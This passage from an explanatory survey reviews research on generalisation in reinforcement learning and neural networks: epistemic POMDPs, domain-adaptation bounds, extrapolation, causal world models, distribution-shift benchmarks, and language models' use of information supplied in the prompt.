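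Copying a teacher who already knows the hidden fact may also fail to teach the student to look for it. Suppose a robot could look through a window to find out which room contains a tool. A teacher who knows the room goes straight there without looking. Even DAgger provides no example of looking, because when the student asks what to do, the teacher names the room. In the bandit, the learner explores without such examples because pulling an arm is both a guess and a test. When gathering information is a separate action, training needs to reward the benefit of taking it.

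### When the hidden fact is the rule itself

An agent may need to explore even when it can see everything. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map that always shows where they are, or look through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95% of the time. In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so reinforcement learning favours using the map. But if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would be better.

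The map contains all the information the robot needs, and the new zoos come from the same distribution as the training zoos. The robot fails because it trained on too few zoos to determine how maps should be read. Several ways of reading them may fit every training zoo but give different results for a new one. In that case, the correct way to read the map is a hidden fact about the new zoo.

Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" refers to the agent's limited knowledge, and a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard mathematical model of a task with hidden information. Each episode of this imaginary task takes place in a single world, drawn at random from all those that fit the training data, with more probable worlds drawn more often. The agent isn't told which world it is in. If the probabilities are right, a policy's average score in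 this task equals its expected score on new levels.

The first experiment turns image classification into a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must choose one of ten labels. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and can guess again, up to 20 times. The picture determines the label, so the best policy for the training pictures always gives the correct label on the first guess.

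Reinforcement learning on 10,000 pictures produced a policy that always gave the same answer to the same picture. On a new picture, it was either right immediately or wrong 20 times in a row. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with two policies that behaved the same way on the training pictures but did better on new ones. After a first mistake, one guessed at random and the other tried the remaining labels in order of probability.

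For example, suppose the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures:

| After a wrong first guess | Average points lost per picture |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same guess | 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 |
| Guess at random from all ten labels | 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 |
| Try the other nine labels once each, in random order | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |

Trying the more likely labels first would reduce the loss further. All three policies classify equally well on the first guess, so the difference comes entirely from how they respond to a wrong guess.

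An agent without memory can't rule out labels it has already tried, but it can hedge by choosing at random. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, with no limit on guesses, it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the probability that the label is right. If one label has an 80% chance of being right and another has 20%, the agent should choose them about 67% and 33% of the time. It then makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1.0 if it chooses them 80% and 20% of the time. An agent with memory can average 0.2 wrong guesses.

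### Results on new game levels

Ghosh and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called LEEP and tested it on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. LEEP trains four policies on different but overlapping samples of the training levels. It penalises each one for differing from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that is likely under at least one of the four. Where the training levels leave the right action unclear, the combined policy can therefore give weight to several actions.

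The experiments used four games in which agents were known to do much worse on new levels than on training levels. After training on 200 levels of each game, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. The two methods scored about the same in BigFish.

With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was lower than the score of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. So longer training on the same levels can make an agent worse on new levels from the same distribution, even though the screen shows everything it needs. More levels would reduce the agent's uncertainty, and with enough of them the otter-finding robot could learn to rely on the map.

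Two further tests on Maze suggest that the way LEEP combines its policies matters. Training four separate policies without the disagreement penalty worked better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Averaging the four policies' probabilities also worked worse than LEEP. Standard methods for making a policy more random are not a reliable substitute. Ghosh and colleagues prove that these methods can do arbitrarily badly, because the amount of randomness does not depend on how uncertain the agent is.

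### When mistakes are permanent

Exploring is easy in the bandit because a wrong pull doesn't affect later choices. Ghosh and colleagues give an example where wrong choices cost more. An agent is equally likely to be in either of two worlds and can choose between three actions:

| Action | Reward in world A | Reward in world B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First switch | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
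| Second switch | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Staying is best for an agent that has no memory and does not know which world it is in, though an agent that knew would never stay. If the agent can remember the reward it receives, it should try one of the switches. It loses 0.5 points on average by doing so but learns which world it is in, and can then earn one point at every later step. If a wrong switch lost the agent 100 points, the first try would lose 49.5 points on average, and exploring would be worthwhile only in a task of at least 51 steps. If a wrong switch destroyed the agent, it could not use what it had learned.

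A policy that is right in almost every possible world can also be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns one point in 99% of possible worlds but loses 200 points in the rest. Its average reward is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 points per step. An agent that chose between this action and doing nothing by coin toss would lose half as much on average.

Permanent mistakes also weaken the guarantees for on-policy training. Ross and colleagues bound DAgger's extra loss over T steps by about u·T·ε, where ε is the error rate and u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert then takes over. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is 3 if a mistake adds at most 3. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be 1,000, and the bound is then 1,000, no better than the one for cloning.

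A learner may still fail even if its error rate keeps falling. Swamy and colleagues consider a learner that walks beside a cliff and steps off with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. The risk at each step approaches zero, but the chance of surviving the first 99 steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × ... × 99/100, or 1%.

The walking robot that Lee and colleagues trained has this limitation, because it learns about the ground by touching it. It can recover from hitting a step, but they note that it will walk off a cliff if someone commands it to. They propose adding cameras or other sensors that can detect the edge in advance, while keeping the robot able to walk by touch when those sensors fail.

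## What happens when the world differs from the training data?

A network often makes more errors in situations that differ from those in its training data, even if its input still determines the correct response. More varied training data can reduce these errors, but no learning method can guarantee good results without assuming something about how the new situations resemble the old ones. Variety alone also does not help if the correct response to the same input has changed since training.

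### Three ways the world can change

A spam filter may learn from the email of one group of people and then have to sort the email of someone else, an example from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010). The new user's email could differ in several ways:

| What changes | Example | Does the message still determine the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| How often situations occur | The new user gets far more invoices | Yes |
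| Which situations occur | The new user gets email in a language missing from the training data | Yes |
| The correct answer | The new user wants a newsletter that earlier users reported as spam | No |

The newsletter is spam for some people and not for others, so its text alone doesn't determine the correct label. Adding the user's identity to the input would make it sufficient again. In the invoice and unfamiliar-language examples, the input remains sufficient as long as the text of every message determines its correct label. The input was insufficient for the traffic lights under glare because the new frames didn't show the colour.

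A change in frequency can have a large effect by itself. Suppose a network is wrong in 1% of common cases and 40% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 1% of the data, its error rate is

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.39%

If they make up half of the data, it is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%

The network is the same in both calculations. Eliminating every error on the rare cases would have lowered the original error rate only from 1.39% to 0.99%, so an engineer who looked at the average might not have thought it worth the effort. But an engineer who has measured the error rate for each kind of case can predict the average for any mix of them. This doesn't work for situations missing from the data, because their error rates haven't been measured.

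### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove a bound that covers all these changes. Let S be the setting that supplied the training data and T the new one. For every rule h in a family H, the error rates in the two settings satisfy

error in T ≤ error in S + ½·d(S, T) + λ

Ordinary training reduces the error in S. The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the inputs are distributed in the two settings, but only counts differences that matter to rules in H. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of the inputs in S and some fraction in T, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error in S and error in T that any single rule in H can achieve.

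The proof compares h with the rule h* that achieves this lowest total:

1. In T, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree.
2. The rules disagree in T at most ½·d(S, T) more often than in S.
3. In S, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the error of h in S, the two errors of h*, which total λ, and half the divergence.

Engineers can estimate the divergence without labels from the new setting. They train a second classifier, from a family that depends on H, to predict whether an input came from S or T. If the best such classifier has an error rate of e on an equal mix of the two, ½·d is about 1 − 2e. The full bound adds a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.

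For example, suppose the best classifier is wrong 45% of the time, so ½·d is 0.10. If the error in S is 2% and λ is 1%, the error in T is at most 13%, apart from sampling error. But if the classifier can separate the two settings perfectly, ½·d is 1 and the bound is above 100%. A large network might easily tell photographs from two cameras apart. The bound would then guarantee nothing, even if the network works well with both cameras.

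λ reflects changes in the correct answers. Suppose the same inputs occur equally often in both settings, but the correct answer is reversed for 30% of them. Any rule gets each of those inputs wrong in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 30%. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when λ is large, we cannot hope to find a good rule for T by training only on S.

### Is it enough that the correct answers stay the same?

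The bound needs both a small divergence and a small λ. It would be simpler to replace either condition with covariate shift, the assumption that only the inputs change. This assumption holds when the input determines the same correct response in every setting, so whether this replacement works matters directly for networks that have all the information they need.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that assuming covariate shift can't replace either condition. The result applies to any learning method that receives labelled examples from the old setting and only unlabelled ones from the new setting, however many examples it receives.

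In one of their examples, each input is a number between 0 and 1. The training inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny step, and their correct answer is always "no". The new inputs are the even multiples, and their correct answer is always "yes". No input occurs in both settings, so no answer has changed. The two sets alternate so closely that any interval contains almost the same share of each. The divergence is therefore very small for rules that answer "yes" below some threshold and "no" above it, but the best such rule for the training inputs is wrong on almost all the new ones.

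In a second possible world, the correct answer for the even multiples is "no". The learner would receive the same data in both worlds, and whatever rule it returned, its error rates in the two worlds would add up to 100%. So for any learning method, there is a world in which it has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more.

Real tasks rarely alternate like this. The theorem shows that a guarantee needs some further connection between old and new situations, even when the input is sufficient in both.

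Another idea is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs, as Spencer and colleagues recommend for some imitation tasks. The same paper shows that this can rescue a rule or ruin it. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "no" between 0.7 and 0.9 and "yes" elsewhere. A rule that answers "yes" below a threshold and "no" above it does best with a threshold of 0.7, and is then wrong only between 0.9 and 1. Suppose all the new inputs fall in that last range:

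| Correct answer for the new inputs | Error without reweighting | Error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Still "yes" | 100% | Close to 0% |
| Changed to "no" | 0% | Close to 100% |

The labelled training data and the unlabelled new inputs are the same in both rows, so they can't show whether reweighting will help.

Stronger assumptions make learning possible, but it may still require many examples. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that the total number needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even if a small, known family of rules contains a perfect one for the new setting. In some cases, however, most of these can be unlabelled examples from the new setting, which often cost much less than labelled ones.

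### What networks do beyond the range of their data

These theorems cover every learning method. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what gradient descent in particular produces. They used simple layered networks of ReLU units, which output their total input if positive and zero otherwise.

Outside the range of the training data, the output of these networks soon follows a straight line in any direction away from the origin. Straight lines fitted to the outputs there explained more than 99% of the variation. The researchers proved this behavior for infinitely wide two-layer networks trained in infinitely small steps, and observed it in networks with various depths, widths and training settings.

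Suppose a network has learned y = x² perfectly for x between −1 and 1. The curve has a slope of 2 at x = 1. If the network's output continues from there in a straight line with that slope, it will be 5 instead of 9 at x = 3, and 19 instead of 100 at x = 10. x always determines y, but more examples between −1 and 1 would not correct these errors.

In experiments, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions when the training data covered enough directions, but the errors were much larger when one input never varied in training or some inputs were always negative. Xu and colleagues connect this to shortcuts, since a dataset that shows camels only in deserts also lacks some combinations of features.

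Building part of the rule into the network can help it extrapolate. For example, the shortest route from a starting point can be found by repeatedly updating each place's distance from the start. Each update adds every neighbour's distance to the length of the road from that neighbour, then takes the smallest sum. If taking the smallest value is built into the network, it only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that networks with suitable built-in operations could solve this and two other tasks on maps that were larger or connected differently than those in training. But choosing the right operation requires either knowledge of the task or an extensive search.

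### Must a robust agent learn what causes what?

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent has low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts, its policy contains an approximate causal model of its environment. Regret is the difference between the agent's expected reward and the highest expected reward possible in that environment.

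A causal model specifies which variables directly influence which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given its direct causes. It can therefore predict the effect of an intervention, in which someone changes a variable from outside. A record of which things tend to occur together generally can't. For example, falling barometer readings predict rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause it.

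The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent has low regret after every "local" intervention on the environment, such as fixing a variable or shifting it by a set amount, and after every random mixture of such interventions.
- The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies.
- Its decision does not influence the parts of the environment that affect its reward. Classifying a photograph meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
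- Some changes in the environment alter the best decision.

The result holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions. The exceptions require precisely tuned probabilities.

The proof finds the point at which the agent's guess changes. Suppose X and Y are hidden variables that can each be 0 or 1, and the agent earns one point for correctly guessing Y. An investigator wants to know p, the probability that Y is 1 after someone sets X to 1. The investigator tells the agent that someone will set X to 1 with probability q, and will otherwise set Y directly to 0. The probability that Y is 1 is then q·p, so an agent with no regret guesses 1 if q·p is above one half and 0 if it is below.

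If the agent switches its guess at q = 0.625, then 0.625·p = 0.5, so p is 0.8. The investigator repeats the test with X set to 0. If the agent now switches at q = 0.833, the probability that Y is 1 is only 0.6. Changing X from outside changes Y, so X must be a cause of Y. (If p were below one half, the investigator would use a mixture in which someone otherwise sets Y to 1.)

An imperfect agent's switch point gives a less precise estimate of p. If the agent's regret is at most 0.02 points, it may switch anywhere that q·p is between 0.49 and 0.51. A switch at q = 0.625 then shows only that p is between 0.784 and 0.816. Richens and Everitt use the same principle to reconstruct the causes of the reward, the causes of those causes, and so on. They prove that when regret is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows at most in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse,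 that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies.

One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To make good decisions straight away, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need similar knowledge to do equally well.

Data showing only that X and Y occur together usually fit both "X causes Y" and "Y causes X". If the training data don't show which is true, more data of the same kind won't either, and no training method can reliably produce an agent that copes with every distribution shift. Richens and Everitt also note that rewarding an agent in many environments during training might not be enough for it to learn a causal model.

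### What the causal theorem leaves open

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, accepts the theorem but objects to the term "world model". The proof shows that an outside investigator can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent has an internal representation of the world that it consults when making decisions. Similarly, economists can work out a utility function from a person's consistent bets, even if nothing in the person's head calculates it.

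The post also objects that the agent learns about each intervention directly, whereas a real agent has to detect changes through its senses. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with unknown shifts is at least as hard, so it requires at least the same knowledge. They are right, but few real agents could meet the theorem's condition without being told about the shifts. In the guessing game, an agent that did not know q and saw neither variable could not tell when to switch. A network that does well on a handful of shifts therefore doesn't necessarily have a full causal model, though Richens and Everitt expect it to have some causal knowledge.

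Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as factory robots.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider new goals instead of new environments. Their agent sees the full state of its environment and can pursue goals with up to n steps. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and let δ be the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. Someone who knows only the agent's policy can then work out P with an error of at most

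√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. But an agent that is good only at achieving immediate results doesn't need to have learned such a model.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a set of test goals, and allows it to choose actions at random. The paper also proves that an agent with a partial view must remember whatever distinguishes situations that the tests treat differently. These results don't show that an agent must learn distinctions that make no difference on the tests. Even a perfect model of what each action does may not determine what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently.

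Engineers may not always need to build causal diagrams into their networks. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without the correct diagram. When the models could observe everything, the diagram made no direct difference to their errors in unfamiliar conditions, but it helped when part of the environment was hidden or its layout changed.

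### New photographs for an old test

The theorems do not show how much accuracy networks lose in practice. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured this loss in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for a shift in the data that they tried to keep as small as possible. They collected 10,000 new test photographs for ImageNet by following the original procedure, searching the same photo website for pictures from a similar period and paying workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10.

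| Test | Network | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |

Chance could account for only about one percentage point of the drop on ImageNet. It also seems unlikely that the drop came from researchers tuning their networks to the original test images over the years. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and later networks tended to lose less accuracy than earlier ones, whereas we would expect such tuning to make them lose more.

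Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the networks scored almost exactly as well as on the original test. Some of the harder images may have contained less information about the correct label, so a higher Bayes error could explain part of the drop.

### New hospitals, fields and cameras

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) better separates the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the new images. It collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. For some of them, the researchers trained one network on the usual data and another on a set that included examples from the new setting, then tested both in the new setting.

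| Task | New setting | Training included the new setting | Training did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find wheat heads in photographs | Fields in other regions | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Identify a genetic change from images of cells | New batches of experiments | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Identify land use from satellite images (worst region) | Later years | 48.6% | 32.3% |

Both networks in each row had the same kind of input, so a lack of information cannot explain the gap. The images contained enough information for a network to do better after training on suitable examples.

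In another dataset, networks had to detect tumours in images of tissue, which hospitals stain and photograph in different ways. The networks were right 93.2% of the time on images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but 70.3% on images from a new hospital.

Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops in performance, so these figures do not represent a typical shift. They also examined real shifts that made little difference, including one where networks recognised objects in road scenes from different places, but left these out of the collection.

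They also tested three methods intended to make networks more robust. CORAL trains the network to produce features with similar statistics in every setting, IRM looks for features that let the same final classifier work in every setting, and Group DRO trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. On nine of the ten datasets, none of them clearly beat ordinary training. The exception was detecting toxic comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

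### Does better accuracy in training conditions carry over?

Improvements that raise accuracy on familiar kinds of data often raise it under distribution shift too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on held-out examples with its accuracy under various shifts. After rescaling both accuracies, they found that many results lay close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the newly collected photographs. For 162 models that classified satellite images, it explained 98.4%.

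Models trained for longer or on more data from the same distribution moved up the line but stayed on it. They were therefore more accurate under the shift, but a gap remained.

Whether the gap would disappear for a perfect network depends on how one extends the line. On the original scale, Recht and colleagues found that

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

This would give a network that scored 100% on the original images only 90.8% on the new photographs. Miller and colleagues used a scale that fits the results more closely, and on that scale accuracy on the new photographs approaches 100% as accuracy on the original images does. The best ImageNet network that Recht and colleagues tested scored 82.9% on the original images, which is too far from 100% to show which prediction is right.

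The tumour images were an exception to the pattern. Models that were about 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals scored from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on the new one. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced this variation but did not eliminate it. A high held-out score was therefore little help in choosing a model for the new hospital.

Recent systems can still be fragile. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tests networks that predict the results of possible actions so that a planning program can choose which action to take. Even mild visual changes sharply reduced the planner's success rate with most of these networks. They tolerated a few distracting objects, but performance fell quickly as more appeared. The size of a network's prediction errors was also a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed.

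### Can training data be broad enough?

One response is to train networks on data so varied that they encounter almost nothing new in use. Results from WILDS and CLIP support this approach. In WILDS, networks did much better when their training included the new setting. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web, did unusually well on tests designed to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers.

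*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests whether CLIP did well only because its huge training set contained images very similar to those in the tests. The researchers removed every training image that was more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images were. Models trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy, and they still did far better under distribution shift than ImageNet-trained models that were about as accurate without the shift.

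Close matches therefore can't explain most of CLIP's advantage. The variety of its data might, but the experiment does not prove this, because many of the remaining images could have shared the tests' general style, such as drawings, without closely matching any particular test image.

More data is not necessarily more varied in the ways that matter. Sarridis and colleagues' comparison of 194 models suggested that careful filtering could matter more than model size. The number of possible feature combinations also grows very quickly as more features vary. A network can handle unfamiliar combinations if it has learned how each feature affects the answer, but not if it has learned a shortcut that works only for common combinations.

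Broad training data often includes a few examples of situations that narrower data would miss. This helps, but learning to handle a rare situation can take a great deal of data. If a situation accounts for one in a million examples and the network needs 1,000 of them to learn it, random collection would require about a billion examples. Someone who knew what to look for could collect the 1,000 directly, but an engineer may not discover that a situation matters until the network fails in it.

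Varied training data also can't make up for an input that no longer determines the answer. If a new user wants the newsletter that everyone else reported as spam, the filter needs some evidence of that user's preferences in its input, and training examples that show how to use that evidence.

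## Do language models answer correctly when everything needed is in the prompt?

Language models don't reliably answer correctly even when the prompt contains everything they need. On two difficult benchmarks in 2026, they met about 70–76% of the individual requirements for a good answer, but met all of them in only about 15–23% of tasks. They sometimes miss or misapply a fact, and often overlook a requirement that the prompt contains but the question doesn't repeat.

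### Why a prompt is a direct test

An experimenter can largely ensure that a language model's context, the material placed in its prompt, determines the correct answer by including every fact and rule the answer depends on. This is often hard to establish for a photograph or a camera feed. Rerunning the test without the context shows whether the model needed it. If a model fails even though people can trace every part of the correct answer to the context, missing information is not the cause.

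To answer from the prompt, a model also needs general knowledge from training, such as English and arithmetic. Its parameters stay fixed while it answers, so these tests measure whether past training produced a general ability to use new material. If a model fails, its training so far was not enough to produce that ability, but more training might still produce it.

### How to judge whether a context is sufficient

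Many systems search a collection of documents and put the results in a language model's prompt. When such a system gives a wrong answer, either the search missed necessary information or the model misused what it received. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to tell these cases apart.

They call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a context with a factual error can count as sufficient. This is looser than the definition of sufficient input given earlier, which requires the input to determine the correct response.

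The labelling was done by a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received each question and context with instructions and one worked example, but not the reference answer. It was right on 93.0% of the 115 cases that people had also labelled. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly accepted four contexts and wrongly rejected four. Checking only whether the context contained the reference answer gave the right label in 80.9% of cases.

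Joren and colleagues then applied this method to three sets of questions. In one set, Musique, each question requires combining two to four facts, and 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient. But models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, usually more often than they declined to answer. The larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did well with sufficient contexts, while smaller ones often gave a wrong answer or none.

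Giving models some context also made them answer more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without context and 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of these extra answers were right despite insufficient context, because the model had already learned the missing fact or guessed correctly.

Models gave answers that were marked wrong despite sufficient context for several reasons. Sometimes the source contradicted the reference answer, so a model that followed its context received no credit. Other times the model failed to combine the facts or do the arithmetic. The researchers could not explain a substantial number of the wrong answers. A few of the contexts were probably insufficient, since about one in 15 labels of "sufficient" was wrong in the test on 115 cases.

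### Not finding, not applying and not noticing

An example from Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, helps distinguish the ways a model can fail. A model receives a long description of a computer system and is asked only to log any anomalies in a stream of events. The description includes a rule that if the stream skips a reserved event number, the log must contain a particular warning, worded exactly as prescribed.

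| Failure | What goes wrong in the log |
|---|---|
| Not finding | The model misses the passage that lists the reserved numbers |
| Not applying | It has the list but fails to work out that the stream skipped one of them |
| Not noticing what the task requires | It reports the skipped number but leaves out the prescribed warning |

A better search tool would help only with the first failure. The other two can occur even if the model can repeat the relevant passage word for word.

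*CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured related abilities separately, using contexts that combine text and images. Some tasks require a model to locate evidence, others to apply new facts using familiar methods, and others to learn a new rule or draw a new conclusion. In July 2026, the best of six models scored about 0.28 out of 1 overall. The model that was best at locating evidence and at learning new rules or drawing new conclusions was not the best at applying new facts. The abilities may therefore be partly separate, though the tasks for each one also covered different subjects.

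### Does a longer prompt make the answer worse?

A longer prompt can make a model perform worse, even if the model finds everything it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and placed irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. They measured the length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming and a simple task of adding three numbers from a list of 50.

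Du and colleagues tested whether a model could still find the evidence by separately asking it to recite the evidence and the question. Any difference from the original counted as a failure. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, correctly recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems in prompts of 30,000 tokens, about as many as in short prompts, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Across their models and tasks, they report that accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though it stayed within the length that the models officially support.

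The irrelevant essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers ran three controls with Llama and a second small model, Mistral 7B:

- **Blank space.** They replaced the essays with spaces. With 30,000 of them, both models still lost at least 7 percentage points on every task. Llama lost 48 points on adding three numbers.
- **Evidence next to the question.** They put the spaces before both the evidence and the question, so that the distance between the two didn't change. Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.
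- **Masking.** They blocked the models from using the filler at all. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy fell by 7.9 to 50 points, depending on the model and task.

In the masking test, the model could use exactly the same words as in the short prompt, and only their positions differed. Du and colleagues connect the performance loss to earlier evidence that training leaves models biased towards certain positions. If that is right, the cause is a form of distribution shift in which familiar words appear in an unfamiliar arrangement.

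Larger commercial models mostly lost less. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the three numbers perfectly. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and Gemini gained 6.2, but a Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers did not test how well these models could recite the evidence, because some of them occasionally refused to do so when the prompt was long. The evidence that models fail despite perfect retrieval therefore comes from the two small models.

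One remedy is to have the model first recite the relevant evidence, then answer from a new prompt containing only that recitation and the question. With 26,250 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler, so shortening the prompt can't explain the whole benefit. On a harder test with 32,000 tokens of documents, GPT-4o improved from 68.4% to 72.4%. The method works only if the model can find the evidence.

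Newer models do much worse on longer tasks, but this has more than one possible cause. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, February 2026) gave agents the same tasks in environments of different sizes. One task was to collect the details of every final exam from a course website and emails and put them in a spreadsheet. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 96.0% of the time when the relevant information took up 8,000 tokens, and 14.7% when it took up 256,000. GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 21.3%.

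These agents had to fetch the information themselves. For most models, the number of searches and other tool calls stopped growing once the environment reached around 96,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 could hold only 200,000 tokens at a time. In the largest environments, an agent may therefore never have had a sufficient context.

### Learning new rules from the prompt

The tests with filler used familiar kinds of problem, whereas CL-bench (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether a model can learn something new from its context and use it. Experts wrote its 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. Inputs average 10,400 tokens and reach 65,000.

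To stop the models from answering from what they already knew, the experts invented material (such as the legal system of a fictional country), altered real material (such as a scientific definition), or used very specialised or recent sources. They then put everything needed for the tasks in the context. To check that the models needed this context, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a sample of 1,000 tasks without it, and the model solved 0.9% of them.

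Each task comes with a list of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average, and a response solves the task only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 graded the responses. Its verdicts agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 graded responses found it more than 90% accurate.

With the context, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of tasks on average. The table shows five of them.

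| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Data and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |

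In the last category, a model has to discover a pattern in data or work out how a simulated world behaves. The ten models solved only 11.8% of these tasks on average. In the other categories, the context states the rules or procedures. Both kinds of context can contain everything a model needs, but inferring a law from measurements takes more work than looking one up. The type of rule also mattered. Every model solved more than 29% of tasks based on legal and regulatory texts, while most solved less than 15% of those based on unfamiliar mathematics.

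Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Since the models could write out intermediate steps, most failures are unlikely to be explained by the limits on what a transformer can compute in a fixed number of layers.

Most models solved about 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but 5–10% of those with contexts over 32,000. Unlike the experiments with filler, this comparison uses different tasks for short and long contexts, so the longer contexts may contain more to learn.

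Dou and colleagues also classified the failures, many of which had more than one cause. GPT-5.1 ignored part of the context in 55.3% of its failures, misused it in 61.5% and broke a formatting instruction in 35.3%. Models that solved fewer tasks tended to ignore the context more often, in up to 66.3% of their failures. All ten models misused the context in 60% to 66% of their failures. Stronger models therefore seem to overlook less of the context, but they still often misuse it.

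In one task, a user wanted a drone to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material and insisted on a command that would skip the safety checks. The manual in the prompt contained no such command. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it and wrote an alternative, which met two of the four requirements. The alternative left out the airspace request that the manual required, and the drone's number and destination, which the user had given.

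Dou and colleagues did not measure how well people do on these tasks. The experts who wrote them already know the answers, and other people may lack the background to understand the material.

### Requirements that the question leaves out

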